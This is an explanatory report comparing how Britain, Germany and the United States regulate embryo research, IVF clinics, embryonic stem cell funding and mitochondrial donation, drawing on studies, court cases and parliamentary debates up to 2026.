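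Under the strictest reading of the Act's limit on fertilising eggs, a German doctor must transfer every embryo that results, up to three, and so risks twins or triplets. Doctors elsewhere can grow several embryos, transfer the most promising one and freeze the rest. Many German doctors now read the limit more loosely and fertilise as many eggs as they think they will need to get one or two good embryos.

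### The United States: a board that did not exist

American IVF researchers could not get federal funding, although nobody had openly decided to deny it. Under federal rules from 1975, the government could not fund IVF research until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal. The board reported in May 1979 that such research was acceptable in principle, on conditions that included the 14-day limit. The department responsible did not act on this advice, and in 1980 it let the board lapse. The rule requiring the board's review stayed in force, so with no board to review proposals, the government could not fund any.

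This de facto moratorium lasted until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Pierre Soupart, a Vanderbilt University researcher whose proposal to study the safety of IVF had prompted the board's inquiry, died in 1981 without receiving his grant. The halt was perverse because the government was declining to fund research into whether IVF was safe just as doctors were about to offer it to the public. From 1996 a budget clause, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, again barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos.

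None of this applied to private money. The first American IVF baby was born in Norfolk, Virginia, in December 1981, and private clinics multiplied. No federal agency licenses them as the HFEA does in Britain. A 1992 law requires clinics to report their success rates to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but those that refuse are mainly just named on a published list. The Food and Drug Administration has rules on screening egg and sperm donors for disease, state boards license doctors, and professional societies issue guidelines on matters such as how many embryos to transfer.

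Under the permissive American regime, a doctor can ignore a guideline. In January 2009 a Californian woman, Nadya Suleman, gave birth to octuplets after her doctor transferred twelve embryos. California's medical board acted only afterwards, revoking his licence in 2011.

The government also lost influence by refusing to provide federal funding. The National Institutes of Health could not enforce rules by threatening to withdraw grants, as it had with recombinant DNA, because the laboratories had no federal grants.

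### Safety, research and trust

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on spare embryos | Under licence | A crime | Legal in most states with private money |
| Creating embryos for research | Under licence | A crime | Legal in most states with private money |
| Egg donation | Licensed clinics | A crime for the doctor | Legal |
| Main authority over clinics | HFEA | Criminal courts and medical bodies | State medical boards |

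Safety is easiest to judge in Britain, because licensed clinics must report to the HFEA. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 percent of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024/25, according to the HFEA's briefing *House of Lords debate* (2026). The average birth rate per fresh embryo transferred rose from 8 percent in 1991 to 31 percent in 2023. Most of that improvement probably came from better laboratory methods, which spread between countries whatever their laws.

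Multiple births are a better test of regulation, since they depend partly on how many embryos a doctor chooses to transfer. Twins and triplets are more often premature, but a patient paying for each attempt may want several embryos transferred at once. In the parliamentary debate that followed, the fertility specialist Baroness Nargund said that multiple births from IVF had fallen from 30 percent in the 1990s to 3 percent (Hansard, 2026). She credited collaborative work by the HFEA, on whose board she sits. From 2009 the HFEA had set clinics a maximum multiple birth rate, which it lowered over time. But American clinics also cut their multiple births sharply under voluntary guidelines, so licensing deserves only part of the credit.

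Britain's IVF sector is also mostly a market, with patients now paying privately for 73 percent of treatment, according to the HFEA. Under licensing, the number of IVF patients grew from just over 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023.

The law's effect on research output is harder to isolate, because the three countries also differ in wealth, research budgets and the size of their universities. British scientists pioneered embryo testing, and in 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York both reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, close to Britain's legal limit. The New York team worked at a private university; American research continued without federal support, but only where someone else would pay for it. German law would have prohibited the experiment.

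The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that campaigns for a longer limit, cites polls from 2017 and 2022 and a public dialogue from 2023 as evidence that people are open to extending it. Being open to a longer limit is different from trusting the regulator, and without comparable surveys from Germany and the United States, these results cannot show that licensing increased public trust.

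### Objections to the British model

Critics have called the 14-day limit arbitrary since its introduction. *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos*, a commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust, calls the point after which an embryo can no longer twin an odd basis for the rule, since no research embryo will become a person, let alone two. Its author suspects that many people support the limit because they wrongly think the primitive streak is the beginning of the nervous system. The Warnock committee had already conceded that biology alone could not determine the limit. It defended the rule by saying that the public needed a clear limit, and inspectors can check an embryo's age far more easily than its moral status. These are good reasons to have a limit, but they would support day 12 or day 17 equally well.

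Others object to the burden of licensing. According to Hansard, Lord Winston, of the 1990 Hammersmith team, told the Lords that HFEA inspectors praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, though nothing they had praised had changed. He blamed jealous inspectors from private practice and said the episode drove his colleague Kate Hardy out of embryo research. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, replied that other countries had admired and copied its model. Both had a personal stake in the argument. Niakan's application took about five months, which is tolerable for a project that runs for years, but one case does not show how long applicants usually wait. A better-run authority could also correct delays and inconsistent inspections without a change in the law.

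Opponents of embryo research have a different complaint, that licensing gradually loosens the rules. They are partly right. In 2001 Parliament added the study of serious disease to the permitted purposes of research. In 2008 it allowed research on embryos that combine human and animal material, and in 2015 it allowed mitochondrial donation. Defenders answer that elected members debated and voted on each of these changes. They did, but the HFEA has also widened practice on its own. In 2001 it decided to let parents choose an embryo whose tissue would match that of a sick brother or sister, and in 2005 the country's highest court confirmed that it had the power to do so. Yet the 14-day limit, which the HFEA cannot change, has stayed the same for more than 35 years.

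A fixed statute can also fall behind the industry. The HFEA licenses physical premises, so it cannot regulate online companies that arrange treatment at other people's clinics. One such company, Apricity, told patients just before Christmas 2024 that it would close on 1 January. Some were in the middle of treatment, and the HFEA had no power to help them. The HFEA also cannot fine clinics. Its main sanction is to suspend or remove a clinic's licence, which may harm the patients it is trying to protect, so it has asked Parliament for the power to impose financial penalties.

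### The 14-day limit now

For its first 25 years the limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory long enough to reach it. Experiments in 2016 changed that. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies the ethics of biology and medicine, laboratories now destroy embryos because the law requires it.

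In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, took the culture of human embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work. It proposed no new limit and, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Human embryo research*, called for public engagement before any change in regulation. The society's guidelines do not override national law, so British scientists remained bound by the 14-day limit.

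After discussing the question in November 2024, the HFEA recommended a limit of 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Between days 14 and 28, scientists could study how the neural tube closes, a process that fails in spina bifida, and could learn more about miscarriage. The new limit would also allow research past the point where some supporters of embryo research in 1984 would have stopped in case the embryo could feel pain.

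Some people accept the present rule but want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before it is extended. *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* acknowledges this argument, though the HFEA decided on balance to support an extension. According to Science Focus, some scientists fear that reopening the question could leave them with tighter rules than they have now. Powell's majority in 1985 suggests that this fear is reasonable.

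The government had not acted by the summer of 2026. In the Lords debate of 4 June, Baroness Deech suggested allowing ministers to extend the limit by regulations, while the Bishop of Chelmsford, a former IVF patient, argued that research should not go past 14 days. The minister said there was no time to reform the Act in the current session of Parliament, according to Hansard. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics planned to publish a review of the rule in the autumn, including the results of a citizens' summit with more than 100 participants.

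Scientists can avoid the limit by studying embryo models, structures made from stem cells that imitate an early embryo and fall outside Britain's embryo research rules. Since 2024 researchers have had a voluntary code of practice, written by the network Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to define the models as distinct from embryos, forbid anyone to implant them, and test a lighter form of oversight. It warns against treating them as embryos, because a similar legal interpretation has in effect halted the research in Australia.

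The Netherlands is loosening a different part of its law. Dutch scientists could use only spare embryos, which are already too old for studying the first moments after fertilisation. Radio Nacional's *Países Bajos autorizó la creación de embriones humanos exclusivamente para investigar* reports that in November 2026 the Senate voted 38 to 35 to let them create embryos for research, while keeping the 14-day limit. The bill was awaiting royal assent at the start of December, according to Blaze Media's *The Netherlands may soon create human beings* (2026), a hostile account from a conservative American outlet.

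## Stem cells: what the United States' limits on public funding did to research, 2001 to 2009

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo a few days old, whose cells have not yet specialised as skin, nerve or muscle. They can keep dividing in the laboratory, and in theory scientists can turn them into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. Adult stem cells, such as those in bone marrow, normally produce only the cell types of their own tissue. Biologists had grown embryonic stem cells from mice since 1981, and in November 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin reported growing the first human ones. Researchers hoped to use them to study early development and to replace cells lost to injury or diseases such as diabetes.

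Thomson's team had to destroy spare IVF embryos to get the cells, so the work met the same moral objections as other embryo research. Supporters replied that clinics would otherwise discard these embryos.

A compromise was possible because one embryo can produce a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing and that laboratories can freeze, copy and share. Hundreds of scientists can work on a line without anyone destroying another embryo. For the next decade, American policy depended on the difference between deriving a line and using one.

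### From Dickey-Wicker to the rule of August 2001

Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, because the Dickey-Wicker amendment barred the federal government from paying for his work. Congress has kept renewing the amendment, a clause of the health budget, since 1996. It bars federal funding for research in which scientists create embryos for study, destroy them, or knowingly put them at serious risk.

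In January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised that the NIH could fund research on stem cells if somebody else had paid to derive them, because the cells were not embryos. The NIH published guidelines on this basis in August 2000 and invited applications. The new administration of George W. Bush put the applications on hold before the NIH had made any grants (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012).

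On 9 August 2001, President Bush announced that scientists could use federal money to study embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not to derive new lines or study any derived later. He did not limit state or private funding. The cut-off date meant that the prospect of a federal grant gave nobody a reason to destroy more embryos.

The funding ban had no condition for ending it, and the number of eligible lines could fall but not rise. Yet Bush was also the first president to fund any research on human embryonic stem cells. His rule was a restriction compared with what the guidelines of 2000 had led scientists to expect, but it was more generous than any earlier policy.

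Congress passed bills to widen the funding in 2006 and 2007. Bush vetoed both, and supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override the vetoes.

### The shortage of usable lines

The administration identified 64 eligible lines, but only 21 became available for distribution, according to The Scientist's *Two stem cell lines lead studies*. Some of the delay was technical. In September 2002 the University of California, San Francisco was distributing one of its two lines, for $5,000 and a signed agreement, and expected preparing the second to take up to another year. UCSF (2002) quoted a team member calling them "touchy, finicky cells". The NIH did not set up a national bank for the 21 lines until September 2005, four years after the rule.

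Laboratories had grown most of the eligible lines on a layer of mouse cells, which contaminated the lines and made them poor candidates for treating patients. Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, add that the lines were genetically very similar to one another. Scientists could not use federal money to replace the eligible lines with better ones.

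Researchers relied mostly on two of Thomson's lines, H1 and H9, which accounted for 941 of the 1,217 requests that the two largest American cell banks had received since 1999. Scott and his colleagues, who compiled the figures, saw this as a harmful loss of diversity. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* challenges the obvious explanation, the funding rule, because scientists outside the United States, whom the rule did not bind, also preferred a few lines. Laboratories have good reason to choose a line that others have already studied, since they can then compare results. American scientists continued to rely on the old lines after the rule ended.

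### Obama's reversal and the Sherley case

President Barack Obama revoked the limits on 9 March 2009. Under NIH guidelines issued that July, scientists could use federal money to study newer lines if the embryos came from IVF and the donors had given proper consent. Dickey-Wicker still barred them from using federal money to derive the lines.

Some scientists ended up worse off. Owen-Smith and colleagues describe a young researcher who had spent months working with HUES9, a Harvard line that readily forms nerve cells. She had state funding and expected to continue with federal money. The NIH then found that the donors' consent forms mentioned only diabetes research, and restricted the line to that use. She told interviewers that she had invested too much to start again with another line and was considering leaving the field.

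James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, scientists who worked on adult stem cells, joined other plaintiffs in suing to stop the funding. They argued that research on a line cannot be separated from the destruction of the embryo it came from, so Dickey-Wicker barred funding for both. In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth agreed and blocked the new guidelines. An appeals court suspended his order within weeks and overturned it in April 2011 in a two-to-one vote. Lamberth then ruled for the government, the appeals court upheld that ruling in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013. The courts left Rabb's 1999 distinction in place, but for more than two years scientists could not be sure their grants were lawful.

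### How much research did the country lose?

Furman and colleagues estimated what American scientists would have produced without the limits. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from a 2001 NIH list and counted the papers that cited them in each year up to 2007. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. American laboratories had pioneered both fields in 1998, but no funding rule affected RNA interference.

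The comparison is in essence a ratio of ratios:

relative US output = (US papers ÷ foreign papers, stem cells) ÷ (US papers ÷ foreign papers, RNA interference)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that American and foreign scientists at first published equally in both fields. Later, for every 100 foreign papers in each field, Americans publish 50 on stem cells and 80 on RNA interference. Dividing 50 by 80 gives 0.625, a shortfall of 37.5 percent. Dividing by the RNA interference ratio matters because foreign science was growing faster than American science anyway. The full model also adjusts for the calendar year and the age of each founding paper.

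Furman and colleagues estimate that American output after the policy was 35 to 40 percent below the level predicted by their comparison. The shortfall was about 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, and averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. In 2003, the worst year, American scientists produced about 40 percent of the expected amount. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Scientists at the top 25 American universities had almost caught up soon after 2003, while those elsewhere only partly recovered. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards. Wealthy universities could find donors, and the Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had raised about $50 million by 2006. It also had to do this work in separate laboratories, apart from anything the federal government paid for. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told The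 Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field because the extra work took resources from other projects.

The estimate has weaknesses. American output was already 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, but most papers published that year must have been under way before Bush announced his rule, since projects take six months to a year to reach print by the study's own estimate. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the presidential election, which is plausible for the later months of 2001. Some of the drop may instead reflect fast growth in the few foreign laboratories that had the necessary skills.

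The result also depends on the comparison. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, the American shortfall appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this test because scientists could switch from human embryonic cells to other kinds, but switching by Americans should have made the shortfall look larger, not smaller. Either the main estimate is too high, or the controversy held back American stem cell research in general.

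By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on total American output after an early lag. They counted papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, rather than papers citing a set of founding papers. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of the 1,847 papers counted, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

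The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since both show a lag in the early 2000s followed by a recovery. Vakili and colleagues averaged over the whole decade and found only 42 papers in the first five years, so the early lag hardly affects their average. The small number of papers also limits what the large early percentages can show, because American scientists fell furthest behind when the field was still tiny.

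The loss is clearer in the derivation of new lines, which Bush's rule and Dickey-Wicker both excluded from federal funding. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, found that from 2002 to 2005 the American share of papers on derivation was 15.8 percentage points below the American share of the field as a whole. Seven permissive countries, including Britain, South Korea and Israel, together had a share of derivation papers 17.8 points above their share of the field. But derivation accounted for less than a tenth of papers in the field. The limits probably delayed American research by a few years, mainly in derivation and at less wealthy institutions, and did little lasting damage overall.

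### State money, private money and moves

California's response was the largest. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state borrowing for stem cell research and created an agency to distribute the money. Science 2.0's *The academic biomedical workforce is aging*, a polemical blog post, calls this a rushed reaction to a ban that never existed. The post is right that Bush had not banned the research, but his 2001 rule left a gap in funding for new lines that the state could lawfully fill.

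State money came slowly. Opponents sued, and *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006), a letter in *Nature Biotechnology*, reported that their challenges were still in the courts in April 2006. No state made research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, so state money cannot explain why American output began to recover in 2004, though it probably helped later. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million for the field, far more than the $88 million the NIH spent on it in 2008.

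The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the federal limits increased total funding by prompting states, companies and donors to contribute. That could be true, but nobody knows how much the NIH would have spent without the limits. The new money also went to fewer places. Vakili and colleagues found that from about 2007 publications rose sharply in the states that had funded research early and fell in those that never did. California alone produced 30 percent of the American papers.

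Few scientists seem to have left the country. Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed American researchers in 2006 and found that stem cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received job offers. A third of the domestic offers came from California, according to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes that his survey recorded too few foreign offers to support firm conclusions, and that scientists who receive offers don't necessarily move. The addresses on scientists' papers from 1998 to 2008 suggest that state and federal laws had only a small effect on where scientists moved.

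American scientists could instead collaborate with researchers abroad, and almost 30 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, Americans worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields Vakili and colleagues examined. Collaboration let Americans work around the funding limits without emigrating, because a foreign partner could derive or study a new line while the American did the parts that federal money could cover.

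### Britain and Germany

In 2001, while the United States was deciding whether to fund stem cell research, Britain's Parliament added the study of serious disease to the permitted purposes of embryo research. This allowed the HFEA to license scientists to derive stem cells from embryos. Licensed scientists must deposit a sample of each new line in a national bank, so that others can use it without destroying more embryos.

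Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 resembled Bush's rule more closely, because it too excluded lines created after a fixed date. To import a line, German scientists had to persuade the Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, that their research had an important aim that could not be achieved by another method. An ethics commission advised on each application. The law also applied to privately funded laboratories, and anyone who imported or used a line without approval risked prison.

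Germany's cut-off date caused the same trouble as in the United States, as the lines grew old and scientists complained that better ones existed abroad. In 2008 parliament moved the date forward by about five years. It also limited the criminal offences to acts within Germany, because scientists had feared prosecution for joining foreign projects that used newer lines.

Vakili and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. Each cell gives the percentage of the world's papers to which scientists in that country contributed.

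| Country | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 | 29 | 34 |
| Britain | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Germany | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Israel | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Germany's share in the restricted field was about half its share in the other two, whereas the American share showed no such drop. Culture and scientific specialisation may explain part of this difference, but it also fits the laws, since American scientists could replace federal money with other funding, while German scientists could not do the research without a permit.

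### Did the limits produce reprogrammed cells?

In August 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported turning ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. They added 24 genes that they thought might keep embryonic cells unspecialised, then narrowed the list until four were enough. In November 2007 Yamanaka's team and one that included Thomson each did the same with human cells. Scientists call these cells induced pluripotent stem cells. Making them destroys no embryo, and they can come from a patient with the disease under study.

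Supporters of Bush's policy saw this as vindicating it. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that month that events had proved the president right. Supporters argue that by limiting funds for one method, the government pushed scientists to find another.

There is little evidence that the American funding limits led to Yamanaka's discovery. He worked in Japan with mouse cells, so the limits did not apply to him. He has said that seeing an embryo under a microscope made him think of his daughters and want an alternative to using embryos. Ethical unease therefore did help to inspire the discovery, but his unease did not depend on the funding limits.

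The discovery also depended on embryonic stem cell research. Yamanaka chose his candidate genes based on what scientists had learned about embryonic cells, and Owen-Smith and colleagues note that human reprogrammed cells were developed rapidly because of skills and protocols from work on human embryonic stem cells. A complete halt to that research might well have delayed reprogrammed cells. But Owen-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may have adopted the technique so quickly because it freed them from the restrictions. On this evidence, the limits may have hastened the spread of reprogrammed cells but probably did not cause their discovery.

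### The NIH pause of 2026

The substitute for embryonic stem cells has since become a reason for new restrictions. On 22 January 2026 the NIH announced that it would stop supporting research on fetal tissue from elective abortions, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. The next day the agency stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for federal funding and asked the public whether other methods could replace them.

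NIH (2026) gave declining demand as its reason for the pause. It had approved its last new line in December 2023, and its spending on embryonic stem cells had levelled off since 2019 while spending on reprogrammed cells rose. Scientists with federal grants can still use the 503 lines already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. They had only 21 lines in the Bush years, so the pause alone should do much less harm than the limits did then.

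Scientific societies objected anyway. The International Society for Stem Cell Research argued that progress in research and treatment still depends on embryonic cells. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, asked the NIH to lift the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*).

The consultation closed on 24 April 2026. The NIH called the pause temporary, pending an assessment of how useful the cells still are, but set no deadline for the assessment. Until the NIH finishes it, an American laboratory can derive a new line with private money but cannot get it approved for federally funded research.

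## Mitochondrial donation: case-by-case licences in Britain, a budget clause in the United States

Ten months after British MPs voted to legalise mitochondrial donation, the US Congress barred its regulator from considering the treatment. Mitochondrial donation gives a child the parents' nuclear DNA and a donor's mitochondria, the structures in a cell that turn food into usable energy. Doctors use it to reduce the risk that a child will inherit an incurable disease. By legalising it, Britain became the first country to let doctors deliberately change DNA that a child can pass on.

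### How mothers pass on the disease

Mitochondria have their own genome of 37 genes, separate from the 20,000 or so in the nucleus. Harmful mutations in the mitochondrial genome can cause seizures, muscle weakness, loss of sight, heart disease and early death. According to Live Science's *8 babies spared from potentially deadly inherited diseases*, inherited mitochondrial disease affects about 1 in 5,000 births. The British government's *Mitochondrial donation consultation* gave a figure of 1 in 200 for mitochondrial DNA disorders of any kind.

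Children get their mitochondria from the egg, because the embryo destroys those from the sperm. Each cell holds many copies of the mitochondrial genome, and how severe a mitochondrial disease is often depends on how many carry the mutation. If all of a woman's copies carry it, all of her children's will too. If only some do, the share can vary greatly from egg to egg, because the mitochondria in each egg descend from a small sample of hers. Mary Herbert, a biologist who helped develop the treatment, told Live Science that affected parents might have a perfectly healthy child or one who dies within days.

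If a woman's eggs carry different amounts of mutant mitochondrial DNA, doctors can test her embryos and choose one with little of it. The fertility clinic in Newcastle prefers embryos with less than 30 percent, and the risk of symptoms increases above 60 percent. Testing doesn't help a woman whose eggs all have high levels. She could avoid the risk by using a donor's egg, but the child would not be genetically hers. Mitochondrial donation is for women who want a genetic link to the child.

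In pronuclear transfer, the method used in Newcastle, an embryologist fertilises both the mother's egg and a donor's egg, normally with the father's sperm. Some hours later each egg contains two pronuclei, one with the egg's chromosomes and one with the sperm's. The embryologist removes and discards the donor egg's pronuclei, then removes the pair from the mother's egg and fuses them into the donor egg. The procedure uses up one fertilised egg to repair another, so it faces some of the same objections as embryo research.

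Spindle transfer makes the same exchange before fertilisation. The embryologist takes the spindle, the structure that holds the chromosomes, from the mother's unfertilised egg, places it in a donor egg whose own spindle has been removed, and then adds the sperm.

With either method, some of the mother's mitochondria are carried over with her chromosomes, so the child usually inherits a trace of them. A girl born after the treatment will pass her mitochondria, mostly the donor's, to her children, and her daughters will pass them on in turn. A boy will not pass his on, because children inherit their mitochondria from their mother.

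### Six years to a vote, two more to a licence

British clinics may place only "permitted" eggs and embryos in a woman. The law's definition, in *Activities governed by the Act*, excludes any with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. In 2008 Parliament let ministers make exceptions for serious mitochondrial disease, subject to a further vote. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* describe a second power, to amend rules that assumed each child came from only one woman's egg. No clinic was ready to offer mitochondrial donation yet, but Parliament would not need to pass another Act when one was.

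| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament creates the power | November 2008 | |
| First expert safety review | April 2011 | 2 years 5 months |
| Both Houses approve the regulations | February 2015 | 3 years 10 months |
| The regulations come into force | October 2015 | 8 months |
| The HFEA allows cautious use | December 2016 | 14 months |
| The HFEA licenses the Newcastle clinic | March 2017 | 3 months |
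| The HFEA confirms the first births | May 2023 | 6 years 2 months |
| Newcastle publishes its results | July 2025 | 2 years 2 months |

Reviews and consultations took up much of the time before the vote. The HFEA convened an expert panel, which reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but kept asking for more experiments. In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that the treatment would be ethical for affected families if research showed it was likely to be safe and effective. It restated this position in *Media coverage of mitochondrial DNA transfer techniques in the UK* (2023). The HFEA consulted the public in 2012, and the government consulted again in 2014 on draft regulations.

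MPs approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015. Three weeks later the Lords voted 280 to 48 against an amendment from Lord Deben that would have blocked them, according to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015). *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* came into force on 29 October.

The regulations made the treatment lawful, but clinics still could not begin. The authority had to be satisfied that the treatment was safe and effective enough before any clinic could apply for a licence (HFEA, fourth expert review, 2016). By then there was a new reason to worry, because in about 20 percent of the stem cell lines scientists had grown from embryos made this way, the mother's mitochondrial DNA had multiplied until it replaced the donor's (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT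 to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, 2025).

In a 2016 post quoted by BioEdge, the American stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler wrote that Parliament's approval had been "more political than scientific". His criticism of the vote was reasonable, since MPs could not weigh findings that appeared a year later. But the HFEA could weigh them, and it had advised clinics to wait for its decision. Its panel recommended cautious use for women with no acceptable alternative, and the authority agreed in December 2016.

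The HFEA's *Regulating mitochondrial donation* requires two approvals. A clinic must first have its existing licence extended, which involves a check of its equipment and its embryologists' skill. It must then apply separately for each patient, and a committee decides whether she faces a significant enough risk of having a child with serious disease. Newcastle is still the only British clinic allowed to offer the treatment.

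The committee had approved 24 patients by late 2021, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. The total reached 32 in May 2023 and 35 in July 2025 (HFEA, 2025).

### What happened to the patients

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published two papers from Newcastle in July 2025. Hyslop and colleagues describe the laboratory work, and *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports on the mothers and children.

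| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Approved by the HFEA | 32 |
| Eggs collected | 25 |
| Fertilisation attempted | 22 |
| Pronuclear transfer carried out | 19 |
| Pregnancy confirmed at seven weeks | 8 |
| Gave birth | 7 |

The seven mothers had eight children, including identical twins, and the eighth woman was still pregnant. About 36 percent of the women who reached fertilisation became pregnant, close to the 41 percent of 39 women who had their embryos tested instead. But each embryo transfer was about half as likely to succeed as in the tested group, at 20 percent against 39 percent, partly because more pregnancies failed within weeks of a positive test.

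The standard blood test, which can detect levels of 3 percent or more, detected no mutant DNA in five of the babies. The other three had 5, 12 and 16 percent at birth. These levels are below those that usually cause disease, and the child with 5 percent had none detectable in her blood at 18 months.

The two highest figures are hard to explain by carry-over alone. In 62 embryos made by pronuclear transfer but unsuitable for treatment, Hyslop and colleagues found an average of 1.2 percent mutant DNA and never more than 3.9 percent. The embryologists also recorded little carry-over in the two procedures concerned. The mother's mitochondrial DNA may have copied itself faster than the donor's, or it may have collected in the cells that formed the baby. British rules do not allow clinics to measure mutant DNA in embryos made this way, so nobody could check them beforehand.

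There is stronger reason for concern in the results of a Greek trial that used spindle transfer to treat infertility. In one of the six babies, 40 to 60 percent of the mitochondrial DNA came from the mother. The mothers had no known mitochondrial disease, so the maternal DNA did not give the child one. If a woman's mitochondria all carried a serious mutation, the same proportion could put her child near or within the range where the risk of symptoms rises. *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* (Costa-Borges and Wells, 2026), co-written by the trial's leader, Nuno Costa-Borges, concludes that recent data still raise questions about how reliably either method prevents disease.

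The treatment that led to eight healthy births may have prevented fewer than eight cases of disease. Five of the babies have mothers with mutations for Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, a form of blindness, and many people with those mutations never lose their sight. The case for benefit is stronger for the other three, whose families had a history of severe or fatal heart disease. None of the seven patients with either of two other mutations, including the most common one in the Newcastle programme, became pregnant.

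All eight children were developing normally. One had a disturbed heart rhythm and high levels of fat in her blood, and both responded to treatment. Another had a mild form of infant epilepsy that stopped without treatment. McFarland and colleagues could not say whether mitochondrial donation caused either child's condition. IVF itself carries a higher risk of heart defects, and the mother of the girl with the heart problem had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy. The doctors could sample only blood and urine, and do not know whether the levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA in these samples reflect those in organs such as the heart and brain.

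Hyslop and colleagues call the treatment a "risk reduction strategy", which fits the evidence better than calling it a cure. Knoepfler was also measured this time. A 2025 post on his blog, The Niche, is titled *Early encouraging mitochondrial donation study produced 8 babies but long road ahead*.

### A regulator that cannot open the application

American clinics and doctors who want to offer mitochondrial donation must submit the same kind of application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as for an experimental drug and wait for approval (Macintosh 2026, *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*). Since December 2015, a clause in the annual spending law has made approval impossible. It forbids the FDA to use its budget to acknowledge applications for research in which scientists create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable genetic modification. The law treats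 any such application as never received.

The second part matters because an American drug trial can normally start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. If the clause had only stopped the FDA from responding, trials could have begun after 30 days without its approval.

The 2015 clause is a de facto moratorium. It reaches further than the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which does not restrict privately funded work, because it prevents the regulator from giving the permission that even a privately funded clinic needs. The clause does not mention mitochondria, but its wording covers mitochondrial donation because the change is heritable.

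The FDA had already asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, whether trials would be ethical. In February 2016 their committee said yes, under strict conditions. It wanted the first trials to use only male embryos, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. But the budget clause had taken effect two months earlier, so the FDA could not consider an application even on those terms.

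Although the clause expires every year, it has not been easy to end, because its supporters only have to keep it in a large budget bill that Congress needs to pass for other reasons. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The clause does not require Congress to examine evidence before renewing it, as Britain did for six years before its vote.

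### The birth after treatment in Mexico

In the best-known early case, an American doctor worked outside both systems. John Zhang, of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, treated a Jordanian woman who had had four miscarriages and lost two young children, according to Superinteressante's *Nasce primeiro bebê do Reino Unido com o DNA de três pessoas*. His team carried out spindle transfer in New York and placed the embryo in her womb in Mexico. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

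Tests on the boy soon after birth found about 2 to 9 percent mutant DNA, depending on the tissue. His parents declined further testing unless he needed it medically, so outside scientists cannot tell whether the level has risen. Families in Newcastle may also refuse tests, but the clinic must offer follow-up under its licence.

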